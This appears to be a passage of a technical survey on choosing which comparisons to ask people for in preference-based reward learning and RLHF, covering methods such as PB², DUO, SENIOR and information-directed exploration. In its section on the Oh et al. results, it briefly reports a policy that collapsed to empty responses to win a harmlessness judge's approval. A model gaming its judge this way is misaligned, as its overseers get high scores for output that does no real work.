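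Another way to reach new behaviour is to train several agents at once. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue that a single agent trained on its current reward produces increasingly similar clips and can get stuck on a mediocre solution. They train three agents with one shared reward model. The first, called the anchor, maximises only the learned reward, as QPA's agent would. The other two also receive a bonus for being distinguishable. A separate network predicts from a state which agent visited it, and the bonus is larger when the network assigns a higher probability to the correct agent. An agent receives the bonus only while its learned reward is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's, so it can't be rewarded for behaviour that is different but useless. People then compare clips from different agents.

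On a small navigation task, QPA and PB² started with the same four labels, and both learned a reward that favoured the upper left of the map, away from the best region. After 20 labels, QPA's agent was still stuck there, while one of PB²'s agents had escaped. This is the same problem as in Pong, but here the escape came from deliberate differences between the agents instead of a lucky shot.

The averages are less clear-cut. In a similar navigation task, where totals closer to zero are better, PB² averaged −211 with four labels, compared with −324 for PEBBLE, which uses older clips, and −406 for QPA. With ten labels, QPA was slightly ahead of PB², at −112 against −127. In a maze where higher scores are better, PB² had the lowest average of the five methods with eight labels but the highest with 20, at 146 compared with 111 for QPA. Each figure averages five runs that often differed widely,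 so the ranking for any given number of labels could easily change. Still, the results suggest that following the current policy is risky when a few early labels have pointed it in the wrong direction.

### Where each source of clips works best

A simulated robot learning to walk is close to the ideal case for on-policy queries. The robot finds slightly better steps by chance, falling does no harm, and its final test is in the environment where it trained. In these conditions, labels about imaginary behaviour add less. When Reddy and colleagues tested their reward models without changing the starting conditions, on both the map with the trap and a handwritten digit recognition task, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

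Synthesised queries make more sense if a mistake could cause damage or if the agent will have to work somewhere unfamiliar. They also need a good model of the environment, which Reddy and colleagues name as the method's main practical limitation. The random exploration that produces the model can itself be dangerous. That danger is easier to justify if the same model is reused for many tasks, and safe demonstrations by an expert could replace some of the exploration.

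Training several agents takes more computation, and is most useful when a task has several quite different solutions or when clips from one agent are too alike to judge. Driss and colleagues found PB² and QPA about equally good on standard walking tasks with a perfect labeller. They then made the labeller answer at random whenever the two clips' true total rewards were within 10 per cent of each other. In two-legged walking, PB² still scored about 750, while QPA scored about 400. The explicit bonus seems to matter here. A version that replaced it with a separate reward model for each agent performed much like QPA, because the reward models ended up nearly the same.

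For language models, rare correct answers pose a similar problem. If a model solves a hard question in one response out of 1,000, only about one in 500 random pairs of its responses includes a correct one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that, for existing algorithms that collect labels during training, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the scale of the reward. The scale is large when preferences are very one-sided, as they are for a question with a single correct solution. They propose a method that avoids this growth by making the model explore deliberately instead of relying on chance to produce the right answer.

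## Which pairs should people be asked to compare?

A thousand clips make nearly half a million pairs, but a person may compare only a few hundred of them. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, and many provide much less. If every reward model that fits the labels so far predicts the same answer with near certainty, that answer adds almost no information.

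Selection rules score the candidate pairs and pick the highest, but they differ in what they count as a useful answer.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose three reward models for Hopper fit the labels equally well. For pair A, each model gives a probability of 0.5 that the person will prefer the first clip. For pair B, the models give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

Predictive entropy, the simplest rule, looks for the answer that is hardest to predict. It averages the models' predictions, calls the average p̄, and computes:

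H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

This is one bit when p̄ is 0.5 and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. Both pairs have an average of 0.5, so both score one bit. But the answer to pair A doesn't help the system choose between its models, because all three gave that answer the same probability. An answer to pair B counts in favour of one model and against another.

Ensemble disagreement detects the difference by taking the variance of the M models' predictions p₁ to p_M:

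(1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

The variance is 0 for pair A and about 0.107 for pair B. Mutual information puts the difference in bits. It measures how much the answer reveals about the reward parameters, which are the numbers that define a reward model, such as its network's weights:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

The first term is the current uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right. For pair A, both terms are one bit, so the mutual information is 0. For pair B, the first term is also one bit, but the second is smaller. The models that predict 0.1 and 0.9 each have an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the model that predicts 0.5 has an entropy of one bit. Their average is 0.65 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.35 bits.

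The result is also how much the system can expect its uncertainty about the reward to fall. Before the question, each model has a probability of one third. If the person prefers the first clip, Bayes' rule changes these probabilities to 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. Uncertainty about which model is right then falls by 0.35 bits, from 1.58 to 1.23. The opposite answer would reduce it by the same amount.

Statisticians call the uncertainty in pair A aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the person's answers and would remain even if the system knew the true reward. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the reward, and labels can reduce it. Pair B has some of each. In *DUO*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object to predictive entropy because it mixes the two kinds and so tends to pick pairs that are a burden to judge. They acknowledge that predictive entropy has done about as well as ensemble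 disagreement in tests with simulated labellers, but those tests don't capture this burden, since a program can answer a hard question as quickly as an easy one.

Variance and mutual information can also rank pairs differently. Suppose there are only two models, which predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for one pair and 0.01 and 0.19 for another. The variance is slightly higher for the first pair (0.010 against 0.008), but the mutual information is nearly three times as high for the second (0.078 bits against 0.029). If the person gives the unexpected answer to the second pair, the model that predicted 0.01 becomes very implausible.

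Each of these scores depends on the models' predictions being a representative sample of those consistent with the labels. In the Pong example, if every network undervalued a winning shot by the same amount, the variance and the mutual information would be zero for the comparison that could correct the error.

### What an answer should change

Other rules start from the set of rewards that are still possible. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. Each possible set of weights w is a point in space, and an answer makes some of these points less plausible. Volume removal picks the query that rules out the most even if the less helpful answer comes back:

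maximise min { E[1 − P(first preferred | w)], E[1 − P(second preferred | w)] }

Here E is the average over the weights that are still plausible. If people never made mistakes, the ideal query would cut the volume of plausible weights in half.

With the Bradley-Terry model, however, this score is the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄. It therefore ranks pairs in the same order as predictive entropy and gives both A and B the maximum of 0.5. Comparing a clip with itself would also score 0.5. Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley-Terry probability with an approximation that speeds up their calculations. An answer that agrees with the weights gets a probability of 1, and one that disagrees gets a smaller value that shrinks exponentially with the difference in reward. If the score uses this approximation, it does distinguish the two pairs, giving 0 to A and 0.30 to B.

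Learning about the reward is useful only if it leads to better behaviour. Three reward models might disagree strongly about whether it is worse for Hopper to fall on its front or its back, while all recommending the same backflip. The expected value of information ignores such disagreements. In its standard form, it compares the best policy the agent could choose after the answer with the best it could choose now:

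EVI = E_answer [ max_π E[V(π) | answer] ] − max_π E[V(π)]

V(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn, and the inner averages are over the plausible reward models. Suppose Hopper can choose between a high flip and a fast flip. Under the model that predicts 0.9 for pair B, the high flip has a value of 1 and the fast flip 0. Under the model that predicts 0.1, these values are reversed, and under the middle model both are 0.5. Before the question is asked, each flip has an expected value of 0.5. After either answer to pair B, the better flip has an expected value of 0.77, so the question is worth 0.27. If the high flip had a much higher value under all three models, the same question would be worth nothing, though its mutual information would still be 0.35 bits.

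The calculation is difficult because it needs the best policy for each possible answer, and finding one policy can take a whole training run. *APRIL* had a similar aim in 2012, but scored a small number of candidate demonstrations instead of training a policy for each answer. Bıyık and colleagues also distinguish between learning the reward everywhere and finding the best trajectory. The version of their method designed to find the best trajectory came closest to doing so when data were very limited, and the version that learned the whole reward could overtake it only after many queries.

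Optimal experimental design comes from statistics, where researchers use it to plan measurements. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the Fisher information of one comparison q in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*:

F(q) = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

Δφ lists the differences between the two clips' features, and p is the answer's probability under the current best estimate of the weights. F(q) is a matrix that shows how precisely the answer would determine each weight and each combination of weights. A D-optimal design chooses the set of queries that maximises log det Σ F(q), the logarithm of the determinant of the sum of these matrices.

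The determinant is larger when the same amount of information is spread more evenly across features. Suppose there are two features, and earlier answers have provided 10 units of information about the first and 1 about the second, so the determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. A query that adds one unit about the first feature raises it to 11, while one that adds a unit about the second raises it to 20, so the rule selects the query about the second feature.

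The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two clips seem equally good, but the formula also contains Δφ, so near-identical clips like those in pair A provide almost no information. Two very different clips that seem equally good are more useful, because the answer shows how the person weighs one feature against another. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses near-ties in this way for language model responses, and proves a limit on the number of labels needed that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem. The formula relies on a single estimate of the reward, so if that estimate is poor, pairs that look tied may not be. Liu, Shi and Sun note that nobody has fully studied how well the approximation works for deep networks.

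### Choosing several questions at once

A system could recompute every score after each answer and ask the single best question. Bıyık and Sadigh found that this took between 79 and 189 seconds per query in five simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing a ball into a basket. Few people would wait three minutes between questions, so systems usually ask a batch of questions at a time, as PEBBLE does.

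The highest-scoring pairs are often near-copies of one another, so they can make a poor batch. Suppose the system asks about pair B and a near-copy for which each model makes the same prediction as it does for B. Each question alone provides 0.35 bits, but together they provide only 0.57 bits because the second answer partly repeats the first. Pair C, for which the models predict 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, also provides 0.35 bits alone. B and C together provide 0.67 bits because they separate the models in different ways.

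Ideally, the system would choose the batch whose answers are jointly most informative, but the number of possible batches is far too large to search. Bıyık and Sadigh instead take the 200 highest-scoring pairs from 500,000 random ones and reduce them to a varied batch of ten. They represent each pair by its feature differences, so that similar questions lie close together, and compare several ways of thinning them out:

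- Greedy selection keeps the ten highest scores and makes no allowance for similarity.
- Medoid selection sorts the 200 pairs into ten clusters and keeps the most central pair of each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but uses only pairs on the outer edge of the cloud, which tend to be further apart.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar pairs, drops the one with the lower entropy, and repeats this until ten remain.

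On a simplified test problem with a simulated labeller, successive elimination performed best of the four batch methods and greedy selection performed worst. Choosing one query at a time needed fewer answers than any batch method, but the batch methods were faster, taking four to six seconds per query. The one-at-a-time method did poorly in two of the other tasks, and the researchers think this was because its search for the best query got stuck.

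They also prove that greedy selection and successive elimination eventually remove almost as much volume as the best one-at-a-time strategy. The guarantee is weak, because with batches of ten it allows for 23 times as many queries to remove 90 per cent as much volume. The proof treats nine of the ten queries in each batch as worthless, so it is not evidence that variety helps.

Ten people then answered 150 queries that successive elimination had chosen. In the driving task, 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible steering in the scenario tested. The learned weights differed between people. One participant preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions as near misses to keep up speed.

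### Questions that people can answer

A clip may get a high uncertainty score because very little happens in it. *SENIOR* gives the example of a robot arm that barely moves. A person learns little about the task from such a clip and may label the pair wrongly. *SENIOR* therefore selects pairs in which both clips contain clear movement and the movements differ.

The method starts with random pairs and measures how tightly the positions of the robot's gripper cluster within each clip. For every position p_t, it estimates a density f(p_t), which is high if the gripper spends much of the clip nearby. The motion score of a pair is:

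m = 1 / (Σ f(p_t) in the first clip + Σ f(p_t) in the second)

The system keeps the 30 per cent of pairs with the highest scores. For each clip in these pairs, it finds v, the direction in which the positions vary most. It then selects pairs with a low value of d = v₁ · v₂, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula is flawed because the direction of greatest variation has no front or back. The sign of v is therefore arbitrary, and two clips of movement along the same line could score either 1 or −1.

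Adding *SENIOR* to PEBBLE raised the average success rate on six simulated robot-arm tasks from 53 to 86 per cent. Part of that gain comes from its exploration bonus, but the bonus and the method of choosing pairs each helped when added separately to another method. The labels came from a simulated labeller that had no trouble with any pair, so the gain from choosing pairs must come from more informative clips. Nobody has shown that people find the questions easier. There is some indirect evidence that ease would matter, since making 10 per cent of the labels wrong sharply reduced performance in one of the tests.

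DUO selects queries that are diverse, uncertain and on-policy. Like Heo and colleagues' method, it favours trajectories that the current policy would probably produce, even if they are old. It then discards any pair where all the reward models favour the same clip, and ranks the rest by the gap between the models' highest and lowest predictions. This gap is 0 for pair A and 0.8 for pair B. Feng and colleagues chose this measure because variance and mutual information may take many models to estimate accurately, and their system has only three.

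To add variety, DUO describes each pair by the predicted difference in reward at every step of the two clips. It groups pairs with similar sequences of differences into clusters and asks about one pair from each. The number of clusters depends on how varied the candidate pairs are. The researchers avoid measuring variety by the robot's positions, because a robot can fail in many different-looking ways and the system might ask about all of them.

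With simulated labels, DUO outperformed PEBBLE and QPA on most of seven walking, running and robot-arm tasks, though it was slightly behind QPA on one running task. Part of its advantage comes from timing, because DUO often uses fewer questions per session and so its label budget lasts further into training. Spreading out the other methods' questions in the same way improved all of them on a four-legged walking task, but DUO remained ahead.

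One person who already knew the task also tried to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. After 150 queries with each method, the DUO agent succeeded in all ten tests, while the PEBBLE agent hardly stood up. This is a large difference, but it comes from one person and one trained agent per method. DUO also doesn't guarantee easy questions, because if the middle model is right about pair B, the person is still equally likely to choose either option.

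Another approach is to ask about whatever earlier teaching left out. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a person's demonstrations and identifies features the person neglected, such as how close a robot carrying coffee came to someone. The system starts with little uncertainty about the well-taught features but treats the neglected ones as unknown. Choosing queries by mutual information then produces pairs that differ in the neglected features, and the system adds a short explanation of what to look at. In simulation, this starting point improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent when queries were few. In a user study, both the starting point and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward.

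### Methods from 2025 and 2026

A selection rule can only choose from the pairs it has, so *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines selection with randomised exploration. Its algorithm draws a random reward from those that are still plausible, trains a policy for it, and pairs a trajectory from this policy with one from a policy trained on the best estimate of the reward. Repeating this with new random rewards produces varied behaviour and avoids the computationally intractable search for the most informative policy.

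The algorithm collects pairs until the determinant of their information matrix, calculated without the factor p(1 − p), has grown by a set proportion. It then builds a batch of queries by repeatedly adding the pair that increases the determinant most. It stops when the batch provides as much information, by this measure, as asking about every pair once. People can answer the whole batch in parallel.

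With high probability, the total reward lost during learning grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves the guaranteed average loss per round. The number of batches grows only logarithmically. This guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and that a standard learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. It doesn't ensure fewer queries, because in the worst case any algorithm with such a guarantee needs a number of labels proportional to the number of rounds. However, the method did need far fewer queries in a test on balancing a pole on a cart, with simulated labels.

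The environment can also affect which comparisons are possible. For example, comparing mud with gravel requires a map that contains both. In *CRED* (2026), the robot selects an environment as well as two trajectories, since the same path may cross different terrain in different places.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate for neural reward models, because it requires a sample of plausible models and training many networks is slow. For a network with 5,000 weights, even a simple bell-shaped distribution needs a table of 25 million numbers to describe how the weights vary together. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) reduce the problem to 200 dimensions, so the table needs only 40,000 numbers. They first train the network on a few labels, record how its weights change, and find the 200 directions that account for most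 of the change. They then adjust the network only along those directions.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, revises the distribution over reward models after each label. The system can then draw 100 models from it with very little computation and use them to calculate mutual information. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, the method predicted held-out labels at least as well as the alternatives and trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks.

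Despite these gains, policies trained on the reward models from all the active methods performed about equally well. Most of the labels were synthetic, and the method assumes that all labels come from one person with consistent preferences. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of people, none of the methods predicted them well. The queries came from fixed collections of recorded behaviour, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with a policy that keeps changing.

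Boundary lookahead changes the rule itself to account for how an answer would affect later questions. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, designed it for assistive robots such as exoskeletons, where a person has to try a setting before anyone knows its effects. The system learns one model of how the settings affect the person, such as their energy use, and another of which effects they prefer. The person compares each new trial with the previous one.

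Before choosing a setting, the system predicts the possible effects and answers and updates both models for each possibility. It then checks how much uncertainty would remain about a group of other settings that it currently can't confidently rank against the previous trial. If U is the average mutual information over this group, the score of a setting is:

U now − E[U after the trial and the answer]

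Ordinary mutual information scores a question by what its own answer reveals, while boundary lookahead scores it by what that answer would settle about other comparisons, including ones whose effects the system cannot yet predict well.

Park and Collins measured how many queries each method needed to predict 90 per cent of preferences correctly. Random selection needed 958, mutual information 563 and boundary lookahead 413. At two minutes per trial, 413 queries would still take nearly 14 hours. When the test left out pairs of nearly equal value, about 50 queries were enough. As the number of kinds of effect grew, mutual information eventually did worse than random selection, while boundary lookahead kept its lead. Park and Collins think mutual information tended to select questions about extreme cases, where the models' predictions differed only because the models had almost no data.

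The better reward model did not always lead to a better final setting. Boundary lookahead and mutual information did about equally well when the system could choose among all settings, and lookahead did better only when new limits ruled some out. All 30 users were simulated, with random errors in their answers and gradual adaptation to the robot. Nobody has yet tried the method on a person wearing a device.

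## Does choosing the questions save answers?

A fair test of a selection rule compares it with random selection. Both methods draw pairs from the same candidates, collect the same number of labels and train in the same way, so only the choice of pairs can explain a difference in the results. Researchers have run such tests since 2017, with conflicting results.

### Tests in games and simulated robots

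Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks the agent performed worse when pairs were chosen by ensemble disagreement than when they were chosen at random. They tested this with a simulated labeller, using 700 labels per run in robotics and 5,500 in most Atari games. They called the variance across their three reward models a crude approximation to uncertainty, and suggested that later systems should choose queries by their expected value of information.

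A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with both comparisons and recordings of human play, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They found that choosing clips by ensemble disagreement did no better than random selection and slowed the reward model's updates, so they picked clips at random.

*B-Pref* reported more favourable results in 2021. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with PEBBLE and compared six ways of choosing pairs, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels and ten runs of each. Ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy both did better than random selection. Selecting for coverage, which meant choosing pairs whose recorded states were as different as possible from those of the other chosen pairs, did no better than random selection and took longer to run. Two hybrids, which first filtered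 the pairs by uncertainty and then selected for coverage, did worse than uncertainty alone.

The uncertainty rules performed best even though they picked more pairs that the simulated labeller called ties. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertain pairs are informative whatever the answer. But these results come from one robot, and the candidate clips all came from the whole replay buffer. Hu and colleagues later got better results from random pairs of recent clips than PEBBLE got by using disagreement to choose pairs from its buffer, so the source of the clips may matter more than the rule for choosing pairs.

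The small ensembles are another reason to expect mixed results. Christiano's and Lee's systems each had three reward models. If models' predictions follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from three models has a standard error as large as the variance itself, compared with about 14 per cent of the variance for 100 models. Picking the highest variance among many candidates will therefore often select pairs that scored high by chance. The *B-Pref* result shows that three models can still be enough to help on at least one task.

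### A tenfold saving with a language model

Language models reduce the computation that larger ensembles need, because many small networks can share one large model's representation of the text. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reported that active selection reached high performance with far fewer queries than selection that ignored uncertainty. Its best rule, double Thompson sampling, draws two plausible reward models at random and compares the response that each one scores highest. However, the labels were used to train only the reward model, and the language model that wrote the responses stayed the same.

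In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, also trained the language model. They started from a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had been trained on examples to follow instructions, but not on preferences. They used each of their 200,000 training prompts, which ranged from creative writing to mathematics, for one comparison.

The simulated labeller was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human preferences. It scored both responses, then chose between them at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes chose the response with the lower score. The researchers measured progress by win rate, the average probability that this labeller would choose the trained model's response over the original model's. They calculated it on 1,000 prompts held out of training.

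They compared four algorithms:

- Offline training collects every label on responses from the original model, fits a reward model to them and then trains the policy.
- Periodic training does the same, but after every 25,600 labels it switches to responses from the latest policy. It then retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- Online training is the loop described earlier, with an update after every 64 labels and a random pair from the policy's 16 responses to each prompt.
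- Information-directed exploration works like online training, but uses the reward model's uncertainty to pick the two responses.

Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. The information-directed algorithm uses 100 versions of the reward model to predict the labeller's choice for each pair, and sends the labeller the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Each version adds the outputs of two small networks to the main reward estimate. One network has random weights that never change, and the other trains on the labels. Training can cancel out the effect of the random network for familiar kinds of response, but not for unfamiliar ones, so the versions' predictions still differ where labels are scarce. This makes a shared mistake, as in the Pong example, less likely. The additional networks increase the number of parameters by less than five per cent.

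One prompt asked whether a comment about watery vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would often pick pairs like the first. If 12 of the 16 responses gave one answer and four gave another, only 48 of the 120 pairs would contain both answers, so 60 per cent of random queries would compare two versions of the same answer. If only one response differed from the rest, this would rise to 87.5 per cent.

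Both online algorithms needed a further change to keep working. In earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then fell sharply. To update the policy, these methods take the predicted probability that a response beats its rival and subtract one half. A response with a 70 per cent chance of winning gets a signal of 0.2, which makes the policy more likely to produce it, and its rival gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a constant of 0.01, the signals would be 0.21 and −0.19, so the policy would move towards good responses slightly more strongly than away from bad ones. With the nudge, training continued without the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also limited the fall in performance, but gave worse final results.

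Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that took offline training more than 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold.

The paper also gives a figure of 1,000 times, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the results of both algorithms:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. The win rate is 0.5 when n equals a and approaches 1 as n grows, faster when b is larger. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the saving is proportional to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ belongs to information-directed exploration and b₂ to offline training. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. The prediction also requires the offline curve to keep its shape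 up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

### How much of the saving comes from selection?

The tenfold saving comes from both using fresh responses and choosing between them. Asghari and colleagues give a multiple only for the full method, but they report that periodic and online training both did much better than offline training. According to the newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, their curves show that these two algorithms help but do not match information-directed exploration. A substantial part of the saving therefore comes from training online, and selection adds to it.

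Online training differs from offline training in more than its use of fresh responses. It includes the nudge, which offline training does not, and it trains the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, whereas offline training uses two random ones. Periodic training would be a simpler test of fresh responses, but it doesn't switch to them until 25,600 labels have arrived, so it is still the same as offline training at 20,000 labels, where the researchers measured the tenfold saving.

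Online training and information-directed exploration are much easier to compare. Both use the nudge, write 16 responses for each prompt and update their models at the same rate. Their reward models differ slightly in structure, but the researchers found that the larger structure did not improve the other algorithms. This comparison is good evidence that selection helped, but it does not show exactly how. The policy also trains directly on the pair that the labeller compared, so some of the gain could come from more varied training examples, in addition to any improvement in the reward model.

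According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration for language models cut the number of answers needed by a factor of two to five, with a narrower range of prompts.

### A test that found no consistent gain

One month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reported that active selection had little to offer. They trained four language models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method has no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on each label, making the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy's own probabilities then define an implicit reward:

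r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the frozen copy's probability, and β sets the scale. In the online version that Oh and colleagues used, the current policy generates the responses, as it does in Asghari's online algorithms.

The selection rule first chooses the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated by sampling responses and averaging their negative log probabilities. From these prompts, it then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Random selection picks pairs uniformly from the same kind of candidate pool.

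The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 training examples for each. Each run had 625 training steps of 64 examples and used every labelled pair for four updates, which implies about 10,000 labels. The labels came from other models. DeBERTa was a deliberately weak judge, Skywork a stronger one and Beaver a safety specialist, and some experiments used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured the win rate against the starting model. They also measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to detect damage that the judge might miss.

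The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations. Win rates are in percent, and benchmark changes are in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.6 ± 15.9 | 0.1 ± 0.4 |
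| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | 78.9 ± 32.3 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Instructions | Gemma-2B | Skywork | 53.0 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 10.5 | −9.6 ± 17.1 | −9.4 ± 16.8 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | 1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |

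Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but some are large, such as the 19-point difference for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness.

Active selection also took about 20 times as much computing time per cycle. Choosing queries and updating the policy took 181 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

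Its clearest advantage was in preventing collapse when Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness. With random selection and the Beaver judge, the benchmark average fell by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Three runs would give roughly those figures if one lost 28 points and the other two lost nothing. In one example of collapse with this model and judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70 per cent, evidently because the judge preferred empty responses, which are harmless.

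Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help stabilise fragile models, but their full results only weakly support this. The average loss exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. Gemma-2B collapsed under both methods when it trained on instruction following with the Skywork judge, and in one combination Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only under active selection. Each combination had three runs, and perhaps only one collapsed in each combination with a large loss, so the difference between six and three could easily be chance.

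### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because they use different baselines. Asghari's tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues compare two methods that both use fresh responses. Oh's random baseline is better compared with Asghari's online algorithm, which already did much better than offline training. But information-directed exploration beat that algorithm too, so some disagreement remains.

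Oh and colleagues think modern language models learn so much in their initial training that any random sample of their responses is informative enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari's Gemma model also had extensive initial training and was larger than any of theirs.

A more likely reason is that the two rules select for different things. Asghari's rule measures disagreement about which response the labeller will prefer. The first stage of Oh's rule measures how unpredictable the policy's writing is, but a model can word an answer in many ways without being uncertain about which is best. As written, the entropy formula also sums over every word, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers. The second stage picks pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, for which the policy already predicts a clear winner. If the difference is 3, the predicted probability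 of that response winning is 0.95, and the labeller's answer gives at most 0.28 bits of information.

Choosing pairs with large differences may help DPO, since it trains directly on the chosen pair. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built two selection rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Their pipeline produced fine-tuned models as good as or better than those from static baselines, with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Unlike Oh's rule, the pipeline also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

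Using a reward model could also affect whether choosing the questions saves answers. In Asghari's system, an informative label improves a reward model, which then scores responses to many other prompts, including some without labels. In DPO, a label affects the policy only through training on that pair. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but their best version was not competitive with their online algorithm.

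The number of labels may also help explain the different results. Oh's runs ended at about 10,000 labels, half the number at which Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving, and the advantage of information-directed exploration over offline training grew with more labels. No single experiment has varied the rule, the reward model and the number of labels separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

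Choosing adds little computation in Asghari's two online algorithms, because both generate 16 responses per prompt whether or not they choose between them, and the ensemble is small. Oh's active method has to generate a candidate pool and then run the language model again to score it, which random selection can avoid. The factor of 20 therefore applies to Oh's method, and other forms of active selection may need much less computation.

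### Would the saving hold with people?

Asghari and Oh both used programs as labellers and measured the results with the same kind of program. A high win rate in these experiments shows that the policy learned what a particular judge prefers, which may include the judge's peculiarities. If the policy learns those peculiarities faster under one selection rule, that rule will appear more efficient even if people would see no improvement.

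These experiments also cannot show how much harder uncertain pairs may be for people to judge. If chosen pairs took a person twice as long to judge as random ones, halving the number of labels would save no time.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* comes closer to human judgement, with labels that people had given for an Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Its selection rule aims to predict the winner of every pair correctly. For each pair, the system estimates the difference in reward and an interval of plausible values around it. If the whole interval is above or below zero, the winner is already clear and another label would be wasted, even if the exact difference is very uncertain. The rule picks the pair with the largest value of:

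D − |d̂|

where d̂ is the estimated difference and D is half the width of the interval. An estimate of 3 with a D of 2 scores −1, because every plausible value is positive. An estimate of 0.2 with a D of 1 scores 0.8, so the system asks about that pair first, although its interval is narrower.

The paper proves that this can make a large difference in a simple case. Suppose there are d separate features and each query concerns just one of them. Every feature has a clear effect on the reward except one, whose effect is a small number ε. A rule based only on the width of the intervals keeps querying every feature until the hardest one is settled, which takes a number of labels proportional to d/ε². The new rule stops querying the easy features early and needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic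 factors.

The paper's problem-specific limit on the number of labels applies to a second algorithm. The limit's main term is close to the minimum any method would need, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that grows as preferences become more one-sided. Both results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

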